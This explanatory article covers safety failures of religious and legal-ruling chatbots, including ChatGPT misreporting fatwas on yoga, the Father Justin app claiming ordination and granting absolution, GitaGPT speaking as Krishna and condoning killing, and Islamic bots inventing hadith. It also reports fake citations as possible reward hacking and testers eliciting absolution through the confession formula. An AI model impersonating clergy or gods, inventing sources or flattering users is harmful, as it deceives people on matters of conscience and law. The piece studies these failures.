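# Safety failures of chatbots that give religious and legal rulings

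## What a religious or legal ruling is, and how a chatbot produces one

People have long taken questions about what they may or must do to religious scholars, rabbis, priests, lawyers and courts, whose job is to answer them. Many now type the same questions into a chatbot, a computer program that replies in ordinary language. Some use general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others use chatbots that religious organisations, companies or governments have built for one tradition or one set of laws. The replies come within seconds, read fluently and usually name a source. Sometimes the source does not exist or does not contain what the chatbot attributes to it. Sometimes the chatbot states the law correctly but applies it to someone the law does not cover. A person who follows a bad answer about a divorce or an inheritance may lose money and may also do wrong by the standards of their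 own religion.

### Information about a law, and a ruling on a case

*Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jana, 2026) collects fourteen published answers from Islamic scholars and institutions on whether a Muslim may go to a yoga class. By Jana's count, eight forbade yoga outright, largely because of its roots in Hindu worship, and six allowed it as exercise if the chants, meditation and spiritual content were removed. This summary of the answers is information about Islamic law that anyone can use.

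A ruling tells a person, or a court, what a body of law requires in a given case. Suppose a woman asks whether she may go back to a yoga class. Her doctor has suggested stretching for her back, and her teacher opens the class with a Sanskrit chant. To answer her, somebody has to choose among scholars' fourteen positions on yoga, find out about the chant, and decide whether the medical reason changes anything. A chatbot can easily slip from describing opinions to giving a ruling, since "What do scholars think of yoga?" and "Can I go to yoga?" can draw much the same paragraph in reply.

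### Who may rule

In Islam, a mufti is a scholar qualified to give fatwas, which are opinions on questions of Islamic law. Fatwas are usually advice. A University of Pittsburgh guide describes them as non-binding, whereas an Islamic judge's decision binds the parties. Muftis commonly work within a school of law (in Arabic, *madhhab*), an established tradition of legal interpretation. Egypt's Grand Mufti, in the Egyptian Gazette, counted eight: the Sunni Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools, the Shia Imami and Zaydi schools, and the Ibadi and Zahiri schools. The schools often answer the same question differently, and more than one answer can be valid. For this reason, *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) tested language models only on questions with a single answer in the texts.

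In Jewish religious law, or halakha, a posek is a rabbi who decides legal questions, especially where earlier authorities disagree or no precedent exists. A posek's written answer is called a responsum (plural responsa). No central body appoints a posek. Instead, other rabbis and the communities that bring the questions recognise a rabbi as competent to decide them.

In Catholicism, the pope and the bishops, who hold the teaching office, or magisterium, settle what the Church teaches, and a priest applies that teaching to a person in counsel or confession. In a state court, a judge decides the case, and the state can enforce the order.

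| Who rules | Training | Sources | Knowledge of the case | Who answers for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mufti | Long study of scripture, Arabic and legal method | Qur'an, hadith, consensus, analogy, earlier opinions | Questions put to the inquirer | The mufti, and the fatwa office if there is one |
| Posek | Long study of Talmud and codes; recognition by peers | Talmud, codes, responsa | The questioner's account, often personal acquaintance | The rabbi, by name, before other rabbis |
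| Priest | Seminary and ordination | Scripture, Church teaching, canon law | Conversation or confession | The priest, to the bishop |
| Judge | Legal training and appointment or election | Statutes and precedents | Evidence and argument from both sides | The judge, through appeal and discipline |

(Hadith are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did, which scholars grade for reliability by their chains of narrators.)

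Much of a mufti's job is learning about the case. *What is fatwa?*, a guide from Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, divides the work into four stages. The mufti forms a full picture of the problem, which includes a duty to question the inquirer, then assigns the matter to its branch of law, derives the rule, and applies it to the facts, revising it if the result would defeat the purposes of the law. Time, place, person and circumstances can each change the answer. For the woman with the bad back, the mufti would need to ask what happens in her class and whether some other exercise would do.

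Islamic tradition allows for mistakes by muftis who are competent and make an effort to answer correctly. Questions on Islam's *What are the characteristics of a person who can give a fatwa?* cites a hadith in which a judge who reasons carefully earns two rewards if right and one if wrong. Some services also have a second person check the answer, as at IslamWeb, where a specialist drafts it and the head of the fatwa committee revises it. Scholars could also decline to answer. According to *What is a Fatwa?*, a short guide on a small Islamic site, Imam Malik, after whom the Maliki school is named, frequently answered "I don't know".

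### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next words. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of the text, including its errors, up to a cutoff date. Further training, typically on human feedback, makes it a helpful assistant but also more likely to agree with the user. This matters when the user hopes the answer is yes. One condition that Questions on Islam sets for a mufti who chooses between the schools is that he must not prefer a view just to please people.

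Before the user's question, the model receives an instruction that the operator wrote and the user normally does not see. This instruction sets limits and a persona, which is the character the chatbot plays. An operator might write that the chatbot is a mosque's assistant, that it follows the Hanafi school, and that it must send every question about divorce to the imam. That last rule is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer when unsure or passing the question to a qualified person. A persona changes how the chatbot writes, but it does not ordain the chatbot or make anyone accountable for its errors. Even so, one AI priest has granted absolution.

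Many systems then add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up passages in a library and gives them to the model to answer from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes a retriever that finds relevant documents and a generator, typically a language model, that drafts the answer and often adds citations. The generator writes its reply a few characters at a time, basing each piece on the instruction, the question, the passages and the text so far. Unless developers add a separate check, no step confirms that a cited work exists.

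### Why models invent references

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in any source but reads as fluently as a true one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but incorrect title.

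Their explanation begins with pretraining. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and the authors prove a bound that connects the two:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no question "is this statement valid?". The other terms are usually small. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to invalid answers (a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in the text. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can learn them only through repetition. The estimate for birthdays uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts that occur exactly once in a sample estimates how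 much the sample has missed altogether. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Like a person's birthday, the number of a fatwa or the volume and page of a court report follows no rule that would let a model work it out. Models seldom misquote a famous verse, because it recurs so often in the training text, but they are more likely to misquote an opinion that a small fatwa office posted once. The form of a citation is very common in the training text, so the model reproduces the form and fills in the details with whatever is likely.

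A finished product does not have to invent answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a fixed list and otherwise returned "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists because of how developers score models. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

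They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold *t*, a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, so answering with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and abstaining is better. The threshold should surely be higher for a question about a divorce than for a trivia question, and this kind of scoring rule would let developers specify that.

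*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, shows a drawback of ordinary scoring. Models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when their two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The more careful system would therefore rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

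Two further explanations concern fake references in particular. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) starts from the fact that training rewards answers that look well supported, and a grader who does not check references cannot tell a fake one from a real one. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that open models from 2026 cite far more than their 2025 predecessors and give more fake references per answer. It conjectures that developers trained the newer models with search tools, and that the models keep citing even without the tools, as in this test. Both explanations fit the theory of Kalai and colleagues but make different predictions about the future. Although the share of references that are invented has fallen since the early models, a user who sees five times as many citations may still see more fake ones.

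### How an answer can misreport a real passage

Retrieval helps. When Bhatia and colleagues gave a small model access to the verses of the Qur'an, its accuracy on their Islamic questions rose from about 22% to 39%. Accuracy reached 49% when the model could search repeatedly and read verses before answering, but about half the answers were still wrong or missing.

The yoga study shows that a chatbot can misreport a ruling even when it links to the correct source. In June 2025 Jana asked GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since superseded, what each of fourteen scholars and institutions had ruled, which is an easier task than giving a ruling. Jana marked eight answers wrong. Three of those marks are disputable, because Jana's own summaries of the rulings from Egypt, Malaysia and a Qatari website leave some room for exercise without religious content, which is roughly what ChatGPT reported.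 The other five answers are clearly wrong. Asked about the preacher Assim al-Hakeem, ChatGPT linked to the correct video, in which he forbids yoga, but reported that he permits it. It also attributed to him the words of a different scholar named al-Hakeem. For a Zambian fatwa office, it cited an opinion on fire cupping as a fertility treatment and concluded that yoga was allowed for medical conditions. In two more cases it reported that no ruling existed and inferred a permissive one, though both institutions had published rulings against yoga.

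All the errors were too permissive, which Jana interprets as a sign of lenient bias. The sample gives only modest support for this, because a wrong answer about a flat prohibition will almost always be too permissive.

One reason a citation can mislead is that the model may not have used the cited passage. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this happens by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. If the answer still gave the original fact, the model had drawn on its training instead of the passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from training, depending on the model. All but the two smallest models cited sources for these claims about as often as for other claims, and software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the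 claims that came from training.

The models were small and the facts simple, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the pattern may. One mid-sized model overrode the passage 4.6% of the time when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. The model overrode a passage more often when it was less like what the model had learned in training. If that holds for rulings, a chatbot is more likely to distort a strict or minority opinion than a common one, even when it has been given the text.

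### Four failures to watch for

- A fabricated citation refers to a text, verse, hadith, responsum or court case that does not exist. Anyone with access to the right library can catch it, because the search comes back empty.
- A misattributed citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim, or credits words to the wrong source. In legal writing, according to *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), hallucination often takes this form. Here the search succeeds, and only a person who reads the source will notice.
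- Implied authority is the impression, from a name, title, manner or host institution, that a chatbot is entitled to rule. Dar al-Ifta asks muftis to be brief, clear and unambiguous, and also not to present a ruling as God's unless a definitive text supports it. A chatbot reproduces the clarity without effort. The restraint has to come from whoever writes its instructions.
- A correct rule can reach the wrong person or school. A chatbot might tell the woman with the bad back, accurately and with a genuine citation, that a respected council permits yoga as exercise. If her class opens with a chant, the council's permission does not cover it, and if her own school's scholars forbid yoga altogether, it was never the answer to her question. Checking the citation would not reveal either problem.

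## Father Justin and GitaGPT: chatbots that speak as a priest or a god

The AI priest that granted absolution was called Father Justin. Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in San Diego that explains and defends Catholic belief, released it on 23 April 2024. The group received far more questions than its staff could answer and hoped that a chatbot drawing on its own articles, talks and tracts would help. In *I just have to take my lumps*, published by the Catholic news site The Pillar, chief operating officer Jon Sorensen said the experiment had cost about $10,000 on top of staff time.

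### A priest for a day

Users spoke their questions into a microphone, and an animated man with a grey beard and clerical dress answered aloud, with the basilica of Assisi behind him. The developers had started with a Franciscan friar called Brother Geppetto. They switched to a parish priest, partly to avoid favouring one religious order, but kept the background. In the launch announcement from Catholic Answers, the IT director, Chris Costello, said a priest suited answers that would be "authoritative yet approachable". He was confident that users would not mistake the character for a human.

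The character's replies made that mistake easier. It told The Pillar's reporter that it had spent 25 years as a priest attached to the Diocese of Assisi. It insisted to the technology site Futurism, "I am as real as the faith we share", according to Al-Sibai, in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*. OSV News, a Catholic news agency, reported that Katie Conrad, an English professor at Kansas University, got it to claim that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and marry her.

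A reporter from The Pillar asked Father Justin to hear a confession, and it offered spiritual guidance, set a penance and recited the words of absolution. When the reporter asked whether Gatorade, a sports drink, could be used to baptise a baby in an emergency, the chatbot answered yes.

Many of its other answers were correct. A writer for the Catholic magazine The Lamp spent two hours trying to trip it up and, in *Electric Priest*, could not find an answer that deserved a reasonable complaint. The questions covered papal heresy, the Second Vatican Council, abortion and blessings for gay couples. Asked for an allegory of the Trinity, it first warned that all such analogies fall short. It also told the writer, in normal conversation, that it could not forgive sins or confer sacraments.

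So the same software both gave and refused absolution. It also gave OSV News contradictory answers. When asked whether it could forgive sins, it replied that as a Catholic priest it had the authority to do so, but when asked directly whether it could hear a confession and give absolution, it said that it could not do this "through this medium" and advised finding a priest.

Confession follows a script: the penitent opens with a set formula and the priest ends with absolution. The model probably followed its instructions when asked directly about the sacrament, but continued the script when given the penitent's formula. Deseret News reports that one woman received absolution after opening with the words that Catholics normally use.

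The persona also made the model more likely to play along. Sorensen told The Pillar that most of the character's backstory was probably written in advance, and that a well-developed character helps keep a model from straying. That may work for tone and subject matter, but a model that stays in character as a priest will tend to do what priests do, including hearing confessions.

Catholic Answers had tested the app for months and, by Sorensen's account, with thousands of people. The developers also fed it questions from callers to the group's radio show, Costello said in *Catholic Answers 'no less resolved' to use AI after 'Father Justin' brouhaha* (Christian, 2024). Those callers ask what the Church teaches and do not confess on air, so that test could not have caught the fault. Gloria Purvis, a Catholic author who has worked in programming, told OSV News that the team had failed at basic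 testing because it had not worked out what people might ask a priest to do.

On 24 April, the day after the launch, Christopher Check, the president of Catholic Answers, announced that the character would become a layman. He explained the original choice in *Just "Justin" for Now* (2024): "We chose the character to convey a quality of knowledge and authority." He added that nobody had expected a user to seek absolution "from a computer graphic". Father Justin stopped responding at about five that afternoon, Eastern time, and came back a few hours later as "Justin", in a button-down shirt. Catholic World Report's *Keeping it real* (2024) dates the launch, withdrawal and return to the three days from 23 to 25 April.

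The new character still had a life story, telling Futurism that it was a lay theologian who had dedicated his life to studying the faith, though it added that it was an AI and not a real man. Catholic Answers later settled on the title "virtual apologist". When other people asked it for absolution, it refused, according to Catholic Review. The writer from The Lamp tried again, arguing that Justin could baptise because he was a lay person and lay people can baptise, and the app answered that it was a virtual assistant.

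In December 2025, after the scandal, Catholic Answers still offered the app on its page *Introducing Virtual Apologist Justin*, by then in Spanish as well. A notice on the page described the app as being for "educational and entertainment purposes only", but further down Catholic Answers promised "reliable, consistent Catholic answers 24/7".

### Why the absolution was void

In Catholic teaching, only a priest authorised by the Church to hear confessions can absolve sins. A bishop must ordain him, and canon law, the Church's legal code, allows only baptised men to be ordained. Software cannot meet any of these conditions, however accurately it recites the words of absolution. Beyond these formal requirements, The Lamp's *A disembodied gospel* argues that confession reconciles a person with the Church as well as with God, and that confessors have training in judging repentance and resolving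 moral doubts.

An invalid absolution can still do harm. The Church teaches that people whose sorrow for sin comes from love of God can receive forgiveness before confessing, if they firmly intend to go to confession as soon as possible. A user who believes that Father Justin has already absolved her has no reason to go. She also loses the secrecy of the confessional. Users registered with an email address and a mobile number, and Check told Christian that his staff had searched the app's log to find out who had got it to make mistakes.

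The Church treats this as a serious offence when a person does it. Under canon 1379, which a reader quoted in The Pillar's comment section, a person who cannot validly absolve but attempts it, or who hears a sacramental confession, automatically incurs an interdict, a penalty that bars them from the sacraments. The reader asked whether the canon applied to Sorensen and his team. That seems a stretch, since it punishes the person who makes the attempt and nobody at Catholic Answers did. But this leaves a gap, because the app did something that would have brought a penalty on a layman.

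The Gatorade answer misstated a rule, a more ordinary error that a chatbot not presented as a priest could also have made. Baptism requires water. The answer was probably the most dangerous reply that any tester obtained, because anyone may baptise in an emergency. A frightened parent could have acted on it at once and wrongly believed that a dying child had been baptised.

The other damage came from the persona. The formula of absolution contains no bad doctrine, but the app was the wrong speaker for it. Once Catholic Answers stopped presenting the app as a priest, it could decline requests for absolution without contradicting itself. The library behind its answers didn't need to change.

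### Magisterium AI, which plays no priest

Magisterium AI is a Catholic chatbot that does not play a character. Longbeard, a company founded by Matthew Harvey Sanders, launched it in July 2023. It retrieves material from a library of church documents, and its answers include references that the user can open. When Sanders asked it at a Rome conference about the Church's view of Islam, it replied that the Church "regards Muslims with esteem" and cited six documents, according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024).

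The library grew from 456 documents at the launch to 26,323 by April 2025. By then half a million people had used the service at least once and had sent it more than two million questions. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025), a study by a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome, reports these figures from Longbeard. A few months later the company claimed up to 100,000 monthly users, according to Brasch's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful*.

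At the launch Sanders said that the system did not hallucinate. The Pillar's *Theology and the machine* tested this in 2023 by asking the chatbot, a seminary professor and a canon lawyer the same questions. The professor won the theology round 6 to 1.5, and the lawyer won the canon law round 4 to 0. The scoring was partly a joke, and the editors admitted to rooting for the humans and awarded them the ties, but two of the chatbot's canon law errors are serious.

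One question was whether a 40-year-old unmarried woman could become a deacon, a member of the clergy ranking below a priest. The chatbot answered that she could if she promised celibacy, because the Code of Canon Law did not specify a gender for permanent deacons. This was wrong, because canon 1024 reserves ordination to baptised men. The model had apparently used only the rules on unmarried candidates and treated the lack of any mention of sex there as permission. It ended by saying that its resources held no precise answer to the question, a caveat that should have come first.

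The other error was listing the presence of a priest or deacon and two witnesses among the requirements for a valid marriage. Catholics need them, but the Church also recognises marriages between non-Catholics that take place without them. Two Protestants who relied on this answer would wrongly conclude that the Catholic Church does not regard them as married.

The chatbot can also give outdated answers. In April 2024 it said "no" when Catholic News Service asked whether a priest may bless people in a same-sex relationship, although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to decide when such a blessing was appropriate. If most of the documents a chatbot draws on are older, its answers will follow them over a new one unless the software accounts for which takes precedence. Sanders replied that the tool was still in testing and that anyone who found an answer imperfect should talk to a human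 being, but the people asking are usually the least able to spot an imperfect answer.

By 2025 the chatbot's answer about women deacons had reversed. Zagano (2025), a scholar who has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, asked it the question three times and described the results in Religion News Service's *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*. The chatbot replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be deacons, and it supported part of its argument with two articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano writes that the Church's recent synod, a worldwide consultation of bishops and lay people, left the matter open.

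The 2025 answer describes current law more accurately than the 2023 one, since no bishop may ordain a woman today, but it wrongly presented a disputed question as closed. Zagano suspects that the programmers and their bots look for documents they like and ignore the rest, but her evidence doesn't show this. Software that retrieves the passages closest to the question, and gives a journal article the same weight as a papal document, would produce the same answer without anyone intending it.

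Catholic sources differ greatly in authority, so it matters how a chatbot weights them. A council's constitution binds Catholics and a professor's essay does not, but both can appear in identical footnotes. Ang, who is more sympathetic to the chatbot, makes a similar point. He asked it hard questions, including how to reconcile Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God with earlier documents that call the Catholic Church the one true religion. He found the answers mostly nuanced but drawn from too few sources, and concluded that a Catholic AI needs more than a large collection of documents. Longbeard gave Ang access to confidential material and Sanders was on the panel that commented on an early version, so the study is informed but not wholly independent.

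Magisterium AI doesn't play a character, but its name still implies Church authority. The magisterium belongs to the pope and the bishops, and Longbeard is a private company. Critics in Public Discourse and Religion News Service object to the name for this reason. The Public Discourse essay adds that citations make an answer look legitimate when it may not be, and that Magisterium AI responded, when asked, that it could misrepresent Church teaching. Its makers deserve credit for that response, but users have to think to ask.

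The citations have one clear advantage over the spoken assurances of Father Justin, an animated priest, which left nothing to look up. A Catholic who doubted the answer on marriage could check the footnotes.

### What Catholic authorities have said

Church authorities have written a good deal about AI in general but little about particular chatbots. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to Ang's summary, it insists that AI is "a tool, not a person", which people easily forget when a machine imitates conversation. It holds people responsible for what AI systems decide, starting with the developers and extending to users. By that standard, Catholic Answers was responsible for Father Justin's absolutions, whatever tricks testers used to get them.

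Pope Leo XIV has encouraged Catholic developers while asking them to take care. In November 2025 he sent a message urging "moral discernment" to the Builders AI Forum, an annual meeting in Rome of people who make Catholic AI products. *Catholic AI* (Shiner, 2026) reports that his 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, compares the internet to a new continent open to evangelisation. After the forum's 2026 meeting, Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican's commission on AI, told Shiner that it would be wrong to demonise the technology but that some decisions should never pass from humans to machines. He gave warfare as an example but did not say whether answering a question about someone's marriage is another.

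Bishops in the United States have taken the same position. Four of them published reflections that draw on the encyclical and treat AI as a tool in human hands (Christian, 2026, *'A tool in human hands'*). The bishops' conference also has a task force that has been talking to technology companies and planning work on education and public policy (Catholic World Report, 2026, *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI*).

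The Vatican commission, created in May 2026, brings together seven bodies, including the department responsible for doctrine. Sanders wants it to help create an official benchmark, a standard test of how faithfully AI models report Catholic teaching. He makes the case in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026), published by Crux, which discloses that Longbeard has sponsored it for years. Sanders has an obvious interest in a test that his own product might pass, but the idea is good provided that the questions include disputed matters and recent changes, where Magisterium AI has gone wrong, and that the scoring rewards answers such as "the Church has not settled this". An official score would also give a chatbot some of the authority that a name like Magisterium AI only implies.

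### Krishna bots and the battlefield

Priests get their authority from a church, which can contradict a false priest, but there is no such check on a chatbot that speaks as a god. Several of these chatbots appeared in India in early 2023. The best known was GitaGPT, which answers from the Bhagavad Gita, a 700-verse Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna advises a warrior. The news site Rest of World reported that year that GitaGPT and similar bots condoned killing when it was a person's duty.

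In *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?*, Ali (2023) found the same after putting more than 120 prompts to these bots for the Indian news site The Quint. Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old Google employee in Bengaluru, had built the first GitaGPT as a weekend project on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its search box read, "What troubles you, my child?" At least four others followed. One spoke as Krishna, and another played a flute, Krishna's instrument, in the background. Kishan Kumar's version was among those that condoned violence. Vineet's version said that disbelievers were "doomed to destruction".

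The answer about killing has a basis in the Gita. The Gita is part of the Mahabharata, a long epic about two branches of a royal family who go to war after attempts at peace fail. As the armies line up, the warrior Arjuna sees his cousins, teachers and friends on the other side. He puts down his bow and tells Krishna, who is driving his chariot, that no kingdom is worth killing them for.

Krishna replies that the self is eternal, so a weapon destroys only the body. He adds that Arjuna, as a member of the warrior class, has a particular duty to fight in a just war and would do wrong by abandoning it. Arjuna should therefore do his duty without attachment to what he stands to gain or lose. *The sword and the sitar* (Goyal, 2025) finds support in the Gita both for non-violence and for the view that violence can become a necessary duty.

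Krishna's argument for fighting depends on Arjuna's circumstances. Arjuna is a warrior by station, the epic presents the war as just, and attempts to make peace have failed. A GitaGPT user is probably a student or an office worker, to whom none of this applies. Without those circumstances, "do your duty even if you must kill" changes from advice to one soldier into general permission to kill. Hindus also disagree about how literally to take the scene. Gandhi, for example, read the battlefield as an allegory of the struggle within a person.

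The persona makes this loss of context worse. Krishna addresses Arjuna as "you", and a reader of the printed Gita can see that he is speaking to someone else. A bot that speaks as Krishna and calls the user "my child" puts the user in Arjuna's place. A user who asks about a quarrel with a neighbour may then receive a verse spoken to a general on the eve of battle as the god's direct reply. Even if the citation is accurate, the bot has given the user guidance meant for Arjuna.

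Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, told Ali that a bot will permit violence if its scripture does. That explains part of the problem, but developers are still responsible because they choose whether the bot quotes a verse in context or presents it as a command. Aaryaa Joshi, a Sanskrit researcher in Pune, said that each verse has four parts, and that nobody can take one part and claim that Hinduism allows killing. A priest who follows these bots, whom Ali calls Ravi Tiwari, would have them give several interpretations in response to open-ended questions. Vineet had not consulted any Hindu scholars before the launch.

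Some answers had no basis in the scripture, which is some two thousand years old. Most of the bots, for example, gave favourable opinions of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Kasliwal said this happens because the underlying general model shapes the answers wherever a developer has not set limits. Vineet himself called it "extremely dangerous" that so many bots were posing as Krishna, because whoever runs one could present a political message as the god's words.

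The web developer Vikas Sahu built another GitaGPT, which gained 100,000 users within days and later added other Hindu deities, according to a report on the Israeli site Madan. Namibian Sun's *People are using AI to talk to God* recounts that GitaGPT, speaking as Krishna, gave an answer that justified killing, and Tabla's *Many Are Turning to Faith-based Chatbots for Spiritual Guidance* reports that Sahu added safeguards after the controversy. In August 2026 the service was still free and still offered advice from avatars of Krishna, according to AP's *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026). The safeguards address the question about killing, but the chatbot still advises strangers in the voice of a god on the basis of a single sentence.

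### Five apps that speak as Jesus

Christian developers have built the same kind of product. Anné Verhoef, a South African philosopher, asked five popular apps six questions and took some of the answers from the apps' web pages. *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots' challenge for theology* (Verhoef, 2025) reports the results, and Daily Maverick (2025) has a shorter account for general readers.

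| App | Who runs it | Who the chatbot said it was | Is there a hell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Jesus | SupremeChaos | Jesus Christ, the son of God | Yes, eternal torment |
| Virtual Jesus | AllStars Productions LLC | Jesus Christ, the Son of God | Yes, eternal separation from God |
| Jesus AI | Mike Furman | Jesus, son of God | Yes, for those who reject God's love |
| Text with Jesus | Catloaf Software LLC | Jesus Christ | No plain answer; stressed God's love |
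| Ask Jesus | WeBible, mainly in South Korea | "A humble vessel" for guidance | No plain answer |

Verhoef found no church behind any of the apps. The web pages for several of them made more modest claims than the apps did. AI Jesus advertised a Christ "fully aware of his existence as an AI", but the app greeted the user with "It is I, Jesus Christ." Text with Jesus had a disclaimer at the foot of its page that it offered no divine insight. Ask Jesus, by contrast, opened with "Hi, I'm Jesus" and described itself as a humble vessel only when Verhoef asked who it was.

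All five apps carried advertising, and Text with Jesus also sold a subscription for 900 rand a year. Verhoef argues that companies that earn money from attention will gradually steer their Jesus towards whatever theology is most popular. This may happen, but his results show little sign of it so far. Three of the five gave an unqualified yes on hell, which is probably not the most popular answer. The study recorded only one reply per question, so it cannot show whether an app answers consistently or how its theology changes over time.

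The disagreement over hell still matters because an app that answers as Jesus names no tradition as its source, so a user cannot tell whose reading of the Bible it gives. A Catholic and a Baptist who ask their own clergy also get different answers on many points, but they know why. Text with Jesus lets users choose a denomination, which then shapes the replies. This makes the source of the answers clearer, but it also means that the app's Jesus gives different views depending on a setting.

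### The makers' defence

The people who build these tools defend them mainly on the grounds of access. Sorensen pointed out that the Catholic Answers radio show answers about eight questions a day, while the website gets more than two million visits a month. Sanders argues that a ban would only push Catholics towards general chatbots that nobody in the Church can see or shape. Sahu told AP that many people in distress have no one to talk to, and that many gurus want money.

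Human advisers also fail people. AP reported on a family in Chennai whose 27-year-old daughter had died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the grieving mother that karma had caused the death and that it was a chance to connect with her inner nature. The dead woman's aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, thought this was cruel, and the family found it easier to turn to chatbots, where they did not face judgment.

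This is a strong argument for having something patient to talk to at any hour, but it gives little reason for a chatbot to speak as a priest or a god. Vaidyanathan praised ChatGPT, which does not claim to be Krishna, and Justin's library was no smaller after the chatbot stopped being presented as a priest.

Sahu defends the persona by arguing that GitaGPT is trustworthy because it is based on the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked AP. But a language model writes the replies, and a devout user has more reason than most to overlook that. Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, told AP that a sacred text needs a community to interpret it. Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches at a Catholic seminary in Minnesota, worries that chatbots are too eager to agree with their users. Agreement could be especially hard to discount when the chatbot speaks as a god.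 Experiments, rather than these cases, are needed to establish how readily people defer to machines.

Some living gurus also have bots. The Indian teacher Sadhguru has an app that answers from a database of his teachings, and Deepak Chopra has a "Digital Deepak". These raise many of the same worries, but Chopra can read what his bot has told someone and disown it. An app that misrepresents Krishna or Jesus is unlikely to be monitored by anyone with the standing to correct it.

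Disclaimers are the easiest remedy, though Vineet, who built the first GitaGPT, doubted that they would do much. He told Ali that a notice could be a gentle reminder, but "if it speaks as it speaks, people will ...". Changing how a chatbot speaks is not much harder. Sorensen guessed that giving Father Justin a new character would take a couple of days, and his team did it in a few hours.

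## Islamic chatbots that invent or misattribute scripture

Most Islamic chatbots get their authority from quoting the Qur'an or hadith, whereas GitaGPT spoke as a god. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad, 2026) compares seventeen Islamic chatbots. Most draw on the Qur'an, hadith or both, but few of their makers disclose much about the model that writes the answers. QuranGPT's makers name GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, while those of SheikhGPT, which plays a virtual scholar, disclose almost nothing. Ahmad warns that an invented text, a weak hadith and a contested legal opinion can look equally authoritative to the user.

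### What makes a hadith citation checkable

One well-known hadith sets the rate of zakat, the obligatory alms, on crops. It is number 1483 in the collection of al-Bukhari, a ninth-century scholar whose book is one of six that Sunni Muslims treat as canonical. Readers can use the collection and number to look it up. The wording (*matn*) sets the rate at a tenth of the harvest for land watered by rain or springs and a twentieth for land the farmer irrigates. The chain of narrators (*isnad*) names each person who passed the report on, back to Abdullah ibn Umar, a companion of the Prophet. Scholars grade each hadith as sound, good, weak or fabricated.

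Each part of a hadith reference allows a different check. Anyone can look up the number and compare the wording, though editions number hadith differently, so a wrong number does not prove that the chatbot invented the hadith. Checking the chain of narrators takes a specialist, who assesses whether each narrator was honest, had a good memory and could have met the next one. But many AI answers mention the Qur'an or hadith without giving the Arabic text, the hadith number or the grade, according to *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026).

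Muslim scholars developed hadith criticism because people forged hadith in the early centuries, for political and sectarian reasons and sometimes to encourage piety. Hadith are a source of law, so a forgery can impose a false duty or prohibition. The canonical collections also contain a warning that anyone who deliberately lies about the Prophet will have a place in the Fire. A chatbot does not intend to lie, and neither does a user who repeats its invention in good faith, but the false report still spreads. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) write in *Ansari*, an account of the Islamic chatbot they built, that a model that invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority".

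*The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) points out that a chain of narrators lets others inspect how a saying reached them, while a language model keeps no comparable record of where its sentences came from. It lists invented chains among the recurring errors of language models. These are easy to produce because the same famous narrators appear in thousands of genuine chains. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts the scholars' method of evaluating chains to claims that AI agents pass to one another, and tests it on physics textbooks.

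### Eighty questions for five chatbots

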